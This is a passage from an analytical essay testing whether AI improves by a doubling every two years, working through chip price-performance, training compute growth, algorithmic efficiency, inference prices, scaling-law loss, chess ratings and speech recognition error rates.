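Tuomi's case on prices is weaker because of an arithmetical mistake. He cited estimates that the price of desktop computers, adjusted for their improving quality, fell by 18% a year from 1976 to 1989, 34% a year from 1989 to 1994 and 41% a year from 1994 to 1999. He converted these rates into halvings every 50, 28 and 24 months, but he used the formula for how long a rising price takes to double. A price that falls 41% a year is down to 35% after two years, so it halves well before 24 months. The correct halving times are 42, 20 and 16 months, so prices in the late 1990s fell faster than the 18-month rule he was disputing predicts.

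Kurzweil replied to Tuomi that the doubling time depends on what is measured, which is true and answers much of the criticism. Transistor counts can double every two years while computing per dollar doubles every year. Kurzweil had already argued in 2001 that speed per unit of cost was the best measure because it captures gains from clever design, such as starting one instruction before the previous one has finished, which a transistor count misses. The corrected desktop prices also fit his view that the doubling time was getting shorter.

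But the reply doesn't help when two estimates of the same thing disagree. Tuomi also cited the economist Ariel Pakes, who estimated that quality-adjusted computer prices fell by only 17% a year between 1995 and 2000. At that rate prices halve every 45 months, compared with every 16 months in the other estimate, which covers nearly the same years. Both estimates are meant to measure how much more computer a buyer got for the money, and they differ because they are based on different ways of valuing the improvements. Measuring operations per second per dollar avoids that judgement but leaves out everything else that makes a computer useful.

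### Kurzweil's formula against real chips

Kurzweil's formula of 2001 is precise enough to test. It gives the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, after inflation, as

10^(6 × (20.4/6)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

For 2023, 20.4/6 is 3.4, and 3.4 to the power 1.23 is 4.505. Multiplying by 6 and subtracting 11 gives 16.03, so the formula's prediction is 10^16.03, or about 1.1 × 10^16 calculations per second. Kurzweil put the capacity of a human brain at 2 × 10^16 and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing around 2023. The formula reaches that level late in 2023.

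Nvidia's H100, the chip AI companies most wanted in 2023, can perform about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI puts its price that year at $30,000. Matching Kurzweil's figure for the brain would have taken about twenty H100s, at a cost of $600,000. Adjusted for inflation, $1,000 in 2001 was worth about $1,720 in 2023. That amount bought 5.7 × 10^13 operations per second, about 190 times less than the formula predicts.

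The result depends on numerical precision, the number of bits the chip uses to store each number. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values and a 4-bit number only 16. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that halving the bits usually doubles the speed, and neural networks can often still work with the less precise arithmetic. Kurzweil didn't say how precise his "calculations" had to be, so the table gives each chip's speed at 16 bits and at the lowest precision that makes it faster. The GB300 is a Blackwell chip that accounted for more than half of spending on AI chips at the end of 2025.

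| Operations per second per $1,000 in 2001 money | H100, 2023 | GB300, start of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's formula | 1.1 × 10^16 | 1.1 × 10^17 |
| Real chip, 16-bit | 5.7 × 10^13 | about 1.1 × 10^14 |
| Shortfall | 190-fold | about 1,000-fold |
| Real chip, lowest precision | 1.1 × 10^14 (8-bit) | 6.5 × 10^14 (4-bit) |
| Shortfall | 95-fold | 170-fold |

The gap is growing because the formula's doubling time is about 11 months in 2023 and keeps shrinking, while real chips have taken closer to two years to double. At 16-bit precision, the H100 of 2023 was about seven years behind the curve, and the GB300 was about nine years behind at the start of 2026.

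These comparisons favour the formula in two ways. They use the manufacturer's top speeds, which chips rarely sustain, and they leave out the rest of the computer, which Kurzweil's $1,000 was supposed to cover. Gaming cards offer several times as many operations per dollar as data-centre chips, but not hundreds of times as many. Google's TPU v6e chip costs the company much less than Nvidia's customers pay for their chips, but even its 8-bit speed per dollar is less than a hundredth of the formula's figure for 2026.

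Kurzweil wrote that his figures from 2000 onwards were for neural-network calculations, which he thought would be at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary ones. Dividing his prediction by 100 to get a target for ordinary calculations would count this saving twice, because the H100 gets most of its speed from circuits built for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks and so already benefits from any such saving. With the division, the H100 misses the target by a factor of only two. It also isn't clear how the saving enters Kurzweil's formula, which has no jump at 2000.

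Kurzweil's own later figures also fall short of his prediction. *The Singularity is Nearer* reports an 11,200-fold gain in computing per dollar since 2005, about a twentieth of the roughly 220,000-fold gain that his formula required between 2005 and 2023. He correctly predicted that computing per dollar would keep growing exponentially, or close to it, for another two decades, but the growth did not keep speeding up as he expected.

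### The part played by shorter numbers

Comparing chips at different numerical precisions can also distort a doubling time. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, has presented a thousandfold increase in AI computing per chip in eight years, a doubling every ten months. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that his 2016 figure was 19 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, while his 2024 figure was 20,000 trillion on 4-bit numbers. The 2024 figure also assumes the chip can skip half of the numbers because they are zeros.

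Shortening numbers from 16 bits to 4 accounts for roughly a fourfold gain, and skipping zeros for a twofold gain. The remaining increase is about 130-fold, or a doubling every 14 months. Engineers can't keep shortening numbers for much longer, since four bits can be halved only twice before one bit is left.

Even in the 16-bit series, part of the growth comes from a single switch to shorter numbers. Nvidia's data-centre chips had no hardware for 16-bit arithmetic before 2016, so Del Sozzo and colleagues used 32-bit speeds for the earlier years. Memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can fetch the numbers it works on, doubled only every 3.4 years. A chip that spends much of its time waiting for data gains little from faster arithmetic. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that these trends will continue at the same rates, because many of the improvements were short-term solutions.

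### How training compute grows fivefold a year

If a dollar buys only 49% more computing each year, training compute can grow fivefold only if developers spend much more. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training a leading model has risen 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying the growth in spending by the growth in computing per dollar gives

3.5 × 1.49 = 5.2

which is close to the measured fivefold growth. Some of the extra money pays for longer runs. Epoch AI found that training time has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Running the same chips 1.4 times as long costs about 1.4 times as much, so the rest of the growth in spending is 3.5 / 1.4, or 2.5-fold. This pays for running more hardware at once. The full split is

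2.5 (more hardware) × 1.4 (longer runs) × 1.49 (cheaper computing) = 5.2

A fivefold increase a year is about 2.4 doublings. More hardware accounts for 1.3 of them, cheaper computing for 0.6 and longer training runs for 0.5. If developers had kept their budgets and the length of their runs fixed, training compute would have doubled every 1.7 years instead of every five months.

The split is approximate because the growth rates cover different years. Growth in the speed of the machines gives a lower total. According to Epoch AI, the leading AI supercomputers have become 2.5 times faster each year since 2019. With training runs also growing 1.4 times longer each year, training compute would grow only 3.5-fold a year (2.5 × 1.4). The difference is too large to ignore, though developers may have devoted a growing share of their machines to a single run or used them more efficiently.

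### Why the spending has to slow down

Run length will probably be the first of these factors to stop growing. Epoch AI estimates that training runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, and that the leading developers will reach this limit around 2027. A company that starts a very long run commits itself to the chips and methods available at the start, while a competitor that waits can use better ones and still finish first. Without the growth in run length, the product above falls from 5.2 to 3.7 a year.

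Spending can grow for longer, but it also has a limit. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, which is close to $40 billion a year. Its spending has grown about fourfold a year. Six more years of that growth would bring it to $164 trillion a year, more than the roughly $120 trillion the whole world produces annually.

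Growth will have to slow well before then, because other people also want to use the world's money, chips and electricity. Investment in AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year. For now, the leading developers can grow faster than the industry by taking a larger share of its chips. Epoch AI expects this to become harder within a few years, when these developers may already have most of the available chips. Their computing could then grow only about as fast as total chip production. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, about half the growth rate of training compute.

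Electricity imposes a similar limit. If each year training compute grows fivefold, runs become 1.4 times longer and chips 1.4 times more efficient, the power needed during a run grows about 2.5-fold a year (5 / (1.4 × 1.4)). The largest AI data centres are already approaching one gigawatt, enough for roughly a million American homes. At that rate they would need ten gigawatts in about two and a half years.

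Once training runs stop getting longer and budgets grow only as fast as the economy, most further growth in training compute will have to come from cheaper computing. If the economy grew by 3% a year and chips kept improving by 49% a year, training compute would double every 19 months. That is much closer to McCarthy's two years than the present doubling time of five months is, and the present rate depends on spending that can't continue.

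### Computing is an input

The two-year figure fits several hardware trends. Operations per dollar on Nvidia's chips, measured at 16-bit precision, have doubled every 2.0 years since 2007, and energy efficiency has doubled at about the same rate. But the sentence McCarthy attributed to Kurzweil was about AI performance, and these figures measure what goes into an AI system. If a dollar buys twice as many operations, a company can run the same model twice as often, train a larger one or charge less. Any improvement in the results depends on the methods as well as the computing.

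Tuomi quotes Moore's example of how little an increase in speed can achieve. Moore replaced a 60-megahertz computer running Windows 3.1 with a 196-megahertz one running Windows 95, and found that many things took longer than before, because the software's demands had grown faster than the hardware's speed.

The capacity of AI chips to run agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps, can grow faster than their computing capacity. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the chips' capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while their computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

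## How fast does AI improve for a fixed amount of computing or money?

AI systems improve when developers use more computing or find methods that get more out of the same computing. To measure the gain from better methods, researchers fix a result, such as 75% on a certain exam, and track the least computing or money needed to reach it. If the computing needed falls by half, algorithmic efficiency has doubled, though only for that result.

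On current estimates, the training compute needed for a given level of ability falls about sixfold a year, halving every 4.6 months. The price of a given test score falls about 13-fold a year, halving every 3.2 months. Both rates are far faster than the two-year doubling Kurzweil claimed, but they measure how quickly the compute or money needed for an existing result falls. It is harder to work out how quickly the results themselves improve.

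### From factory plans to photographs

A well-known early example comes from linear programming, a mathematical method for finding the best plan under constraints, such as the cheapest way for a factory to fill its orders. *Designing a Digital Future*, a 2010 report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, credits the example to the German mathematician Martin Grötschel. One production-planning problem would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and methods of 1988, but took about a minute in 2003.

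Eighty-two years is about 43 million minutes, so the speed-up was about 43 million-fold. The council attributed a factor of roughly 1,000 to faster processors and the remaining factor of roughly 43,000 to better algorithms. Over fifteen years, these factors mean that processors doubled in speed about every 18 months and algorithms about every 12.

Linear programming suits this kind of measurement because the best plan in 1988 is still the best plan in 2003, so only the time needed to find it can change. But this was one problem, and others may have gained much less. The council also cited Grötschel's figure for mixed-integer programming, where some quantities must be whole numbers. Algorithms for solving these problems became about 30,000 times faster between 1991 and 2008, a doubling every 14 months.

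Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI applied the same idea to neural networks in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). Their baseline was AlexNet, a network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012. They looked for the least compute needed to train later networks to the same accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. By 2019 that amount had fallen 44-fold, and they estimated that efficiency had doubled every 16 months.

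Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, cites this figure alongside a much faster one from the AI Index, a yearly statistical report. Between late 2022 and late 2024, the cost of matching the language model GPT-3.5 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell more than 280-fold, halving every three months. Lu warns against comparing the two figures directly, because Hernandez and Brown counted the computing needed to train a network, while the AI Index tracked the cost of inference, which means running a trained model.

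### Sixfold a year

Measuring progress in language models takes a more elaborate method than it did for AlexNet, because few language models are built to reach the same target. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, starts from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of text it was trained on. If newer models make fewer errors than the formula predicts, the difference measures how much methods have improved. Ho and colleagues estimated a gain of about threefold a year, or a doubling every seven or eight months.

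*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a later paper by Ho and other colleagues, places models that took different tests on one scale of ability and adds data on the compute used to train each model. Any rise in ability that growth in training compute can't explain must come from better methods. According to Epoch AI's summary of the work, the training compute needed for the same ability falls about sixfold each year.

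This split is hard to make precisely because each year's leading models tend to have both newer methods and more computing than the previous year's. The higher figure may also be partly due to a difference in what the two studies measured. The 2024 estimate used errors in predicting text, whereas test scores also reflect the further training that developers give a model after it has learned to predict text.

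Multiplying a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency by the fivefold yearly growth in training compute gives 30-fold yearly growth in "effective compute", the computing a developer would have needed for the same result with the old methods. That is 4.9 doublings a year, 2.6 from efficiency and 2.3 from extra computing.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in ability in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, less than a fifth of what xAI used for Grok 4 in 2025.

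Kaplan added that public estimates of the training compute of Claude models have typically been too high, which could mean the sixfold figure is too low. If the estimates were double the true value for the newest models but correct for models three years older, efficiency would have grown 432-fold (2 × 6³) in three years, or 7.6-fold a year. If they were too high by the same factor for old and new models, the sixfold figure would not change.

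AI progress could still slow considerably if computing stopped growing. Kaplan called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it to find out which new methods work.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually Be 60× per Year* (2025), gave a much higher estimate. It estimated that the computing needed to match an existing model falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. A commenter objected that the result came mainly from including Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods with a lot of computing.

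The objection matters because an inefficient starting point can make methods appear to improve when they haven't. If a developer reaches a new level of performance with ten times the computing that the best methods of the day required, the next efficient model to reach that level will show a tenfold gain, even if nobody has discovered anything in between. As the commenter accepted, later models do reach the same level with that much less computing, but this doesn't mean the best methods have improved tenfold.

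### Gains that grow with scale

The gain from a new method can also depend on how much computing a developer uses. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers for "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the network works on each word. The design might save about 10% in a training run of 10^20 operations but make a run of 10^25 four times as efficient.

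In another of Davidson's invented examples, a company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025, then trains a better one in 2026 with new methods and 3 × 10^25 operations. The old methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the 2026 model, so efficiency has grown 3.3-fold. If the company had tried the new methods with only 10^25 operations, the old methods could have matched the result with 2.5 × 10^25, a 2.5-fold gain. This gain is smaller only because the company used a third as much computing.

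Davidson guesses that the bias is small because AI companies measure their progress every few months, and training compute doesn't grow much in that time. But the effect could still add up. If training compute grows more slowly once budgets reach their limits, the yearly gain in efficiency may shrink too.

A small-scale experiment found much slower progress than sixfold a year. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han took a published model design and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025. They trained models with different combinations of design and text, using up to 10^19 operations, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. Better text made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient.

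Patel and Han found that the two gains were mostly independent, so we can multiply them to get a total gain of about 44-fold in six years. This is 1.9-fold a year, or a doubling every 13 months. A sixfold gain every year would have given 47,000-fold over the same six years.

Scale and methods that companies keep secret probably each explain part of this thousandfold gap. The experiment also covered only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Patel and Han think better designs helped mainly by making very large training runs possible, since older designs tended to break down or run out of memory. An efficiency ratio can't express this kind of progress well, because if the old method fails at a certain size, no amount of computing would let it match the new one.

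### The science test

AI users care more about the price of an answer than the cost of training. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, a report for Epoch AI, tracked the lowest price of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that price has fallen by about 47% a quarter. At that rate, the price after a year is 7.9% of what it was (0.53⁴), or about one-thirteenth.

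One example comes from GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology at the level of a PhD. According to Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% in January 2025 at an average cost of 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for four hundredths of a cent. The rounded prices differ by a factor of 750, and Roodman and Bye give the fall as 725-fold. The halving time is

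T = 18 × 0.693 / ln 725 = 12.48 / 6.59 = 1.9 months

or about 81-fold a year. At the average pace of 13-fold a year, the price would have fallen only 47-fold in those 18 months.

Much of the difference comes from timing. Roodman and Bye found that prices fall fastest when a level of performance is new, by 66% a quarter (75-fold a year). Two years later, they fall by 32% a quarter (4.7-fold a year). If the decline slows steadily between those rates, the price of a new level of performance falls about 140-fold in the first 18 months. The fall in the example was still five times as large.

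The choice of dates may explain some of what is left. The lowest price stays the same until a cheaper model comes out, then drops at once, so a calculation that ends with the release of a very cheap model includes all of the latest drop. The effect can be large. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast...* (2026) reports that the cost of reaching a fixed score on the mathematics test FrontierMath changed little between 2025 and 2026, then fell sharply in the middle of 2026. People who need one example to illustrate a trend are also likely to pick a striking one.

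Different tests also give different averages. Roodman and Bye found that prices fell 7- to 10-fold a year for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reviews earlier work with an even wider spread. One group of researchers found falls of between 10-fold and 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. Another found falls of 24.5-fold a year for MATH 500 and 3.2-fold for AIME 2024, both sets of mathematics problems.

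Even for a single test, the estimated rate can depend on how the researcher fits a line to the data. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* uses three methods to fit the prices of reaching fixed scores on Aider Polyglot, a programming test. An ordinary fit, which treats the scatter around the line as variation in price, gives a halving time of 2.4 months, or a 31-fold fall per year. Treating the scatter as variation in dates gives 1.0 month, or 3,200-fold per year, and a compromise between the two gives 1.4 months, or 365-fold per year. A longer record with less scatter would bring the three estimates closer together.

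### What goes into a price

A price can fall without any improvement in AI methods. Some of the 13-fold fall comes from cheaper chips, which give about 49% more computing per dollar each year. Dividing 13 by 1.49 leaves an 8.7-fold fall from everything else, including changes in profit.

Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance, until competitors catch up. If a company charges ten cents for an answer that costs two cents to produce, and a rival then forces the price down to four, the price has fallen by 60% with no technical progress. But the premium on any one level can disappear only once. After two years, when most of it should be gone, prices are still falling 4.7-fold a year. Excluding the effect of cheaper chips leaves about 3.2-fold, close to the threefold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 for training.

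Models with open licences offer another check, because any company can run them and sell the service, so sellers have little room to charge a premium. *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?* shows that their prices fell much more slowly than model prices in general, and more evenly across levels of quality. This also suggests that competition explains part of the overall fall. Subsidies, unlike a premium, could lower prices. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article objected that users were paying less than the real cost because investors were covering AI companies' losses.

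Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one, is harder to classify. The small model gives similar answers at much lower cost, which is a real gain for the user. But somebody had to build the large model first, and the price of the small model's answers may not cover that expense. Distillation can therefore keep lowering the price of new levels of performance only if somebody keeps paying for large models.

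Developers can also spend more on training to make a model cheaper to use. Patel and Han note that leading models are trained on up to 100 times as much text as would use training compute most efficiently for models of their size. The extra text makes training less efficient, but it lets a smaller model perform as well as a bigger one, which lowers the cost of each answer.

In *The Price of Intelligence*, the economist Zhu (2026) tried to build a price index for AI from 21,024 prices for 3,208 models. Tracking each model's own price from month to month, as statistical agencies do for software, Zhu found a fall of about 10% a year. This method misses most of the change because companies usually sell a better model rather than cut the price of an old one. After adjusting for quality, Zhu found that prices fell by 52% a year, halving every 11 months.

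That is still far slower than a 13-fold fall. Zhu's index follows prices across the market, while Roodman looked for the cheapest model that reaches a given score, a measure that suits a buyer who is always ready to switch models. Zhu also measured the price per token (a word or piece of a word), and a newer model may need fewer tokens to answer the same question.

Zhu found that the price of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer, increased their token use faster than the price per token fell. This is consistent with Roodman's result, since the price of an answer as good as last year's can fall sharply while people spend as much as before to get better answers.

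Zhu then left out the tests that might be contaminated, meaning that models may have seen the answers in training. The ranking of the models hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.998 between the old and new orders. But the yearly change in the price index moved by 0.49 log points, or a factor of 1.6, so even a nearly correct ranking can give the wrong rate of progress.

The table puts the main estimates together. All of them are faster than one halving every two years.

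| Fixed result | What falls | Period | Fall per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution of one planning problem | Computing, through better algorithms | 1988–2003 | 2.0-fold | 12 months |
| AlexNet's accuracy on photographs | Training compute | 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold | 16 months |
| Test scores of small language models | Training compute | 2019–2025 | 1.9-fold | 13 months |
| Language models' errors in predicting text | Training compute | 2012–2023 | about 3-fold | 7 to 8 months |
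| Language models' ability across many tests | Training compute | to 2025 | about 6-fold | 4.6 months |
| Score on a test, cheapest model | Price per question | 2023–2026 | about 13-fold | 3.2 months |
| Quality of model, whole market | Price per token | 2025–2026 | 2.1-fold | 11 months |

### What a doubling of efficiency buys

AI results improve much less than in proportion to computing, so a sixfold gain in efficiency makes AI much less than six times better for the same amount of computing. This differs from fuel efficiency in a car, where using half as much fuel per mile doubles the distance on a full tank.

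The usual measure here is pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text. For each word, one takes the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next, and the loss is the average of −ln(probability). A model that always gave the right word a probability of one in ten would have a loss of ln 10, or 2.3. In Lu's version of the scaling law, loss depends on effective compute C as

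L = E + K × C^(−κ)

where E is the loss that no model can avoid, because nobody can predict text perfectly, and K and κ are constants. Lu sets κ at 0.063. Doubling C then multiplies the avoidable part of the loss, L − E, by 2^(−0.063), or 0.957. Twice the effective compute removes only 4.3% of it.

Suppose a model has a loss of 2.00, of which 1.70 is unavoidable. Doubling effective compute reduces the avoidable part from 0.300 to 0.287, and the total from 2.00 to 1.99. Halving the avoidable part would take 2^(1/0.063), or about 60,000, times as much effective compute.

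The value of κ makes a big difference, and researchers disagree about it. Ho and colleagues started from the scaling law that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, which has exponents of 0.34 for model size and 0.28 for data. If a developer balances the two as well as possible, κ is 0.34 × 0.28 / (0.34 + 0.28), or 0.154.

| | κ = 0.063 | κ = 0.154 |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidable loss removed by doubling effective compute | 4.3% | 10.1% |
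| Effective compute needed to halve avoidable loss | 60,000-fold | 90-fold |
| Time to halve it at 6-fold growth a year | 6.1 years | 2.5 years |
| Time to halve it at 30-fold growth a year | 3.2 years | 1.3 years |

If effective compute doubles every T months, the avoidable loss halves every T/κ months. Exponential growth in compute therefore makes the avoidable loss fall exponentially, but at a far slower rate. Lu concludes that efficiency must keep doubling for AI to keep improving at an affordable cost.

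If we define AI performance as the inverse of avoidable loss, halving the loss doubles performance. If effective compute grows 30-fold a year, performance would double every 3.2 years or every 1.3 years, depending on κ. The two-year claim falls between these figures. Better methods alone increase effective compute sixfold a year, and at that rate performance would take more than two years to double for either value of κ.

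The trouble with this definition is that a small change in loss can accompany a very large change in what a model can do. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict text, and published loss measurements for the company's models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examined the figures for 13 models, which OpenAI had tested on its own computer code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026.

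Loss fell by less than 0.1 in the more than three years before the acceleration, even though over the same period OpenAI went from GPT-3.5 to models that could score 75% on a PhD-level science exam.

Part of the explanation is that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3. The two models had roughly the same pretraining loss, so the scaling law would predict about the same performance. But GPT-4o scored 127 for general capability and o3 scored 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

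## Do test scores and game ratings show a doubling?

Pretraining loss leaves out much of what an AI system can do, so most people judge AI by its results, such as the games it wins or the questions it answers. When McCarthy gave his lecture, chess and speech recognition already had long records of such results. Chess programs were doubling their odds of winning about every two years, while speech recognisers took about six years to halve their mistakes. Scores on newer tests have doubled within months, but a percentage score can double only from 50% or less. The best-known index that combines these tests has an arbitrary zero, so it has no meaningful doubling time.

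### Chess and the 120-point rule

Chess organisations rate players by a method that the physicist Arpad Elo devised, which predicts results from the difference between two ratings. If player A is rated d points above player B, A's expected share of the points is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a draw counts as half a point to each side. Dividing A's share by B's gives the odds:

E / (1 − E) = 10^(d/400)

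The odds double when 10^(d/400) equals 2, so d is 400 × log₁₀ 2, or 120.4 rating points. A program that gains 60 rating points a year therefore doubles its odds against a fixed opponent every two years. If the two start equal, the program's share of the game points rises from 50% to 67% after two years, 80% after four and 89% after six.

MacHack IV, the first chess program to enter a tournament, drew one game and lost four in 1967. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) reports that the best programs had reached about 2,000 points by 1980, and that the average gain over four decades was around 50 points a year. At that pace, the odds of beating a given opponent double every 2.4 years. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) found a slower rise of 37.6 points a year between 1957 and 2019, or a doubling every 3.2 years.

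The Swedish Chess Computer Association kept a more uniform record by playing programs against one another under tournament conditions. Its leading program had 1631 points at the end of 1984 and 2791 at the end of 2003, three months before McCarthy's lecture. The top rating rose by an average of 61 points a year, so the odds doubled every 1.97 years. By this measure, the statement McCarthy attributed to Kurzweil was almost exactly right about chess.

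The match is partly luck, because 196 of those points came in the first year. A straight line fitted to the ratings of all the year-end leaders up to 2003 rises by 56 points a year, which doubles the odds every 2.2 years. The pace varied a lot over shorter periods.

| Period | Leading program's rating | Points per year | Odds double every |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984–1993 | 1631 to 2235 | 67 | 1.8 years |
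| 1993–2003 | 2235 to 2791 | 56 | 2.2 years |
| 2003–2008 | 2791 to 3238 | 89 | 1.3 years |
| 2008–2013 | 3238 to 3241 | 1 | 200 years |
| 2013–2020 | 3241 to 3573 | 47 | 2.5 years |
| 2020–2023 | 3573 to 3586 | 4 | 28 years |

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* treats the Swedish ratings from 1984 to 2018 as a straight line with one notable jump, in 2008, equal to about four years of ordinary progress. The line summarizes the three decades fairly well, but someone who used it in 2008 to predict the next five years would have been wrong by about 270 points.

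The association stopped publishing its list at the end of 2023, after three years in which the leader had gained only 13 points. Chess may leave little room for further gains. If perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, as most experts believe, the best programs will draw more of their games as they improve, and their ratings will bunch together even if they still find better moves.

Other groups still publish ratings, but they can't extend the Swedish series. Stefan Pohl Computer Chess, a testing site, sets the engine Stockfish 19 at 3905 points by convention and rates other engines relative to it. Pohl warns that engine ratings have had no realistic human equivalent since engines became superhuman. CCRL (2026), a group of volunteer testers, gave Stockfish 18 a rating of 4103 in February 2026 for one variant of chess with a shuffled starting position. In July it gave the same engine 3827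 for another variant. The 276-point gap doesn't mean the engine got weaker, because each list has its own zero. Only differences within a list are meaningful.

Even within one list, the largest rating differences are inferred indirectly. The top programs on the Swedish list in 1984 and 2020 are 1,942 points apart, which implies odds of about 72,000 to one in favor of the later program. Nobody has played the games needed to check this figure, which comes from linking each program to slightly older ones and assuming that the odds multiply along the chain.

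### Faster machines or better programs?

Better hardware produced some of these gains. Grace estimates, from very noisy evidence, that it accounts for about half. Thompson and colleagues put the share much higher. They found that a tenfold increase in computing was associated with a rating 242 points higher, and that differences in computing explained 88% of the variation in ratings. The programs they studied used 38% more computing each year, which is 0.14 of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale. That growth accounts for about 34 (0.14 × 242) of the 37.6 points gained per year.

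The problem with the higher estimate is that programs improved over the same decades as computers. A statistical fit of ratings against computing power alone will therefore include some of the gains from better programming in the estimated effect of computing power.

The Swedish list helps separate the effect of better programs from that of faster hardware, because the testers sometimes kept the same kind of machine for years. From 2001 to 2007 the leading programs ran on a 1,200-megahertz Athlon computer, and the top rating rose by 226 points, or 38 a year. From 2008 to 2016 they ran on a faster machine with four cores, and the top rating rose by 128 points, or 16 a year. Across both periods, better programs alone added about 25 points a year. That is roughly half the list's long-run average of 54, as Grace estimated. At 25 points a year, the odds of winning double only every 4.8 years.

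The jump in 2008 had both causes, because the testers moved to the new machine in the same year that a much stronger program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. Grace notes that the average program gained 120 points from the change of machine, which doubles the odds. The top rating rose by 303, so about 180 points came from the better program.

The choice of chess measure matters as much as the choice of period. Grace cites an estimate that a program needs six times the speed to search one level deeper in the tree of possible moves. If speed doubles every two years, each extra level takes a little over five years. A program would then need 36 years to double its search depth from seven levels to 14, although its odds of winning would double many times in that period.

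Thompson and colleagues found a similar pattern outside games. In weather forecasting, ten times the computing improved predictions three days ahead by about a third of a degree. They conclude that linear improvement in results requires exponential growth in computing. If they are right, Moore's law produces linear gains on most practical measures, and those gains appear as a doubling only if someone converts the results into odds.

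### Words misheard

Kurzweil gave no accuracy figures for his speech recognition example. Engineers measure accuracy by the word error rate, which is the number of words a program gets wrong, leaves out or wrongly inserts, divided by the number of words spoken. For recorded telephone conversations, IBM reported error rates of 43% for its 1995 system, 15.2% for its 2004 system and 5.5% for its 2017 system.

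From 1995 to 2004, the halving time was 9 × 0.693 / ln(43 / 15.2), or 6.0 years. From 2004 to 2017, it was 8.9 years. If errors had halved every two years from 1995, IBM's system would have misheard about 2% of words by the time of McCarthy's lecture, rather than 15%. The recordings differed between years, so these halving times are approximate, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Here too, repeatedly halving the error rate eventually stops being useful. IBM measured an error rate of 5.1% for professional transcribers on the same kind of speech. When people disagree about what a speaker mumbled, there is no agreed answer to score a program against.

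Two studies that Grace cites help explain the slow pace. In both, the error rate for broadcast news fell linearly while the amount of training speech grew exponentially. Another researcher extended such lines to zero errors and estimated that reaching that point would take between 600,000 and 10 million hours of speech, the upper figure being more than 1,100 years of continuous audio.

Progress was slower still in parsing, the task of working out the grammar of a sentence. Grace lists accuracies of 90% for 1992 and 93.2% for 2008. At that rate errors would take 29 years to halve, though the tests are not strictly comparable. So in 2004 McCarthy could have found good support for his "No" in language, the field closest to his interest in common sense, but very little in chess.

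### Why percentages bend

Most modern AI tests report a percentage. Suppose a model's ability rises steadily, so that its odds on a typical question grow at a constant rate k. If p is the share of questions it gets right, then p grows at the rate

k × (1 − p)

When p is close to zero, the score's relative growth rate is nearly k, so its growth looks exponential. The rate falls to half of k when the score reaches 50%, and to a tenth of k at 90%. The score therefore follows an S-curve, with a slow start, a steep middle and a flat top.

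The score would start near zero, climb and level off below 100% whether ability rose steadily, accelerated or slowed down, though the curve would be steeper in some places and shallower in others. A flattening score may therefore mean only that the test has run out of hard questions, and a score that is rising quickly may mean only that models have just reached the range of ability the test covers.

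Scores on the Remote Labor Index are in the steep part of their curve. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025, and Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

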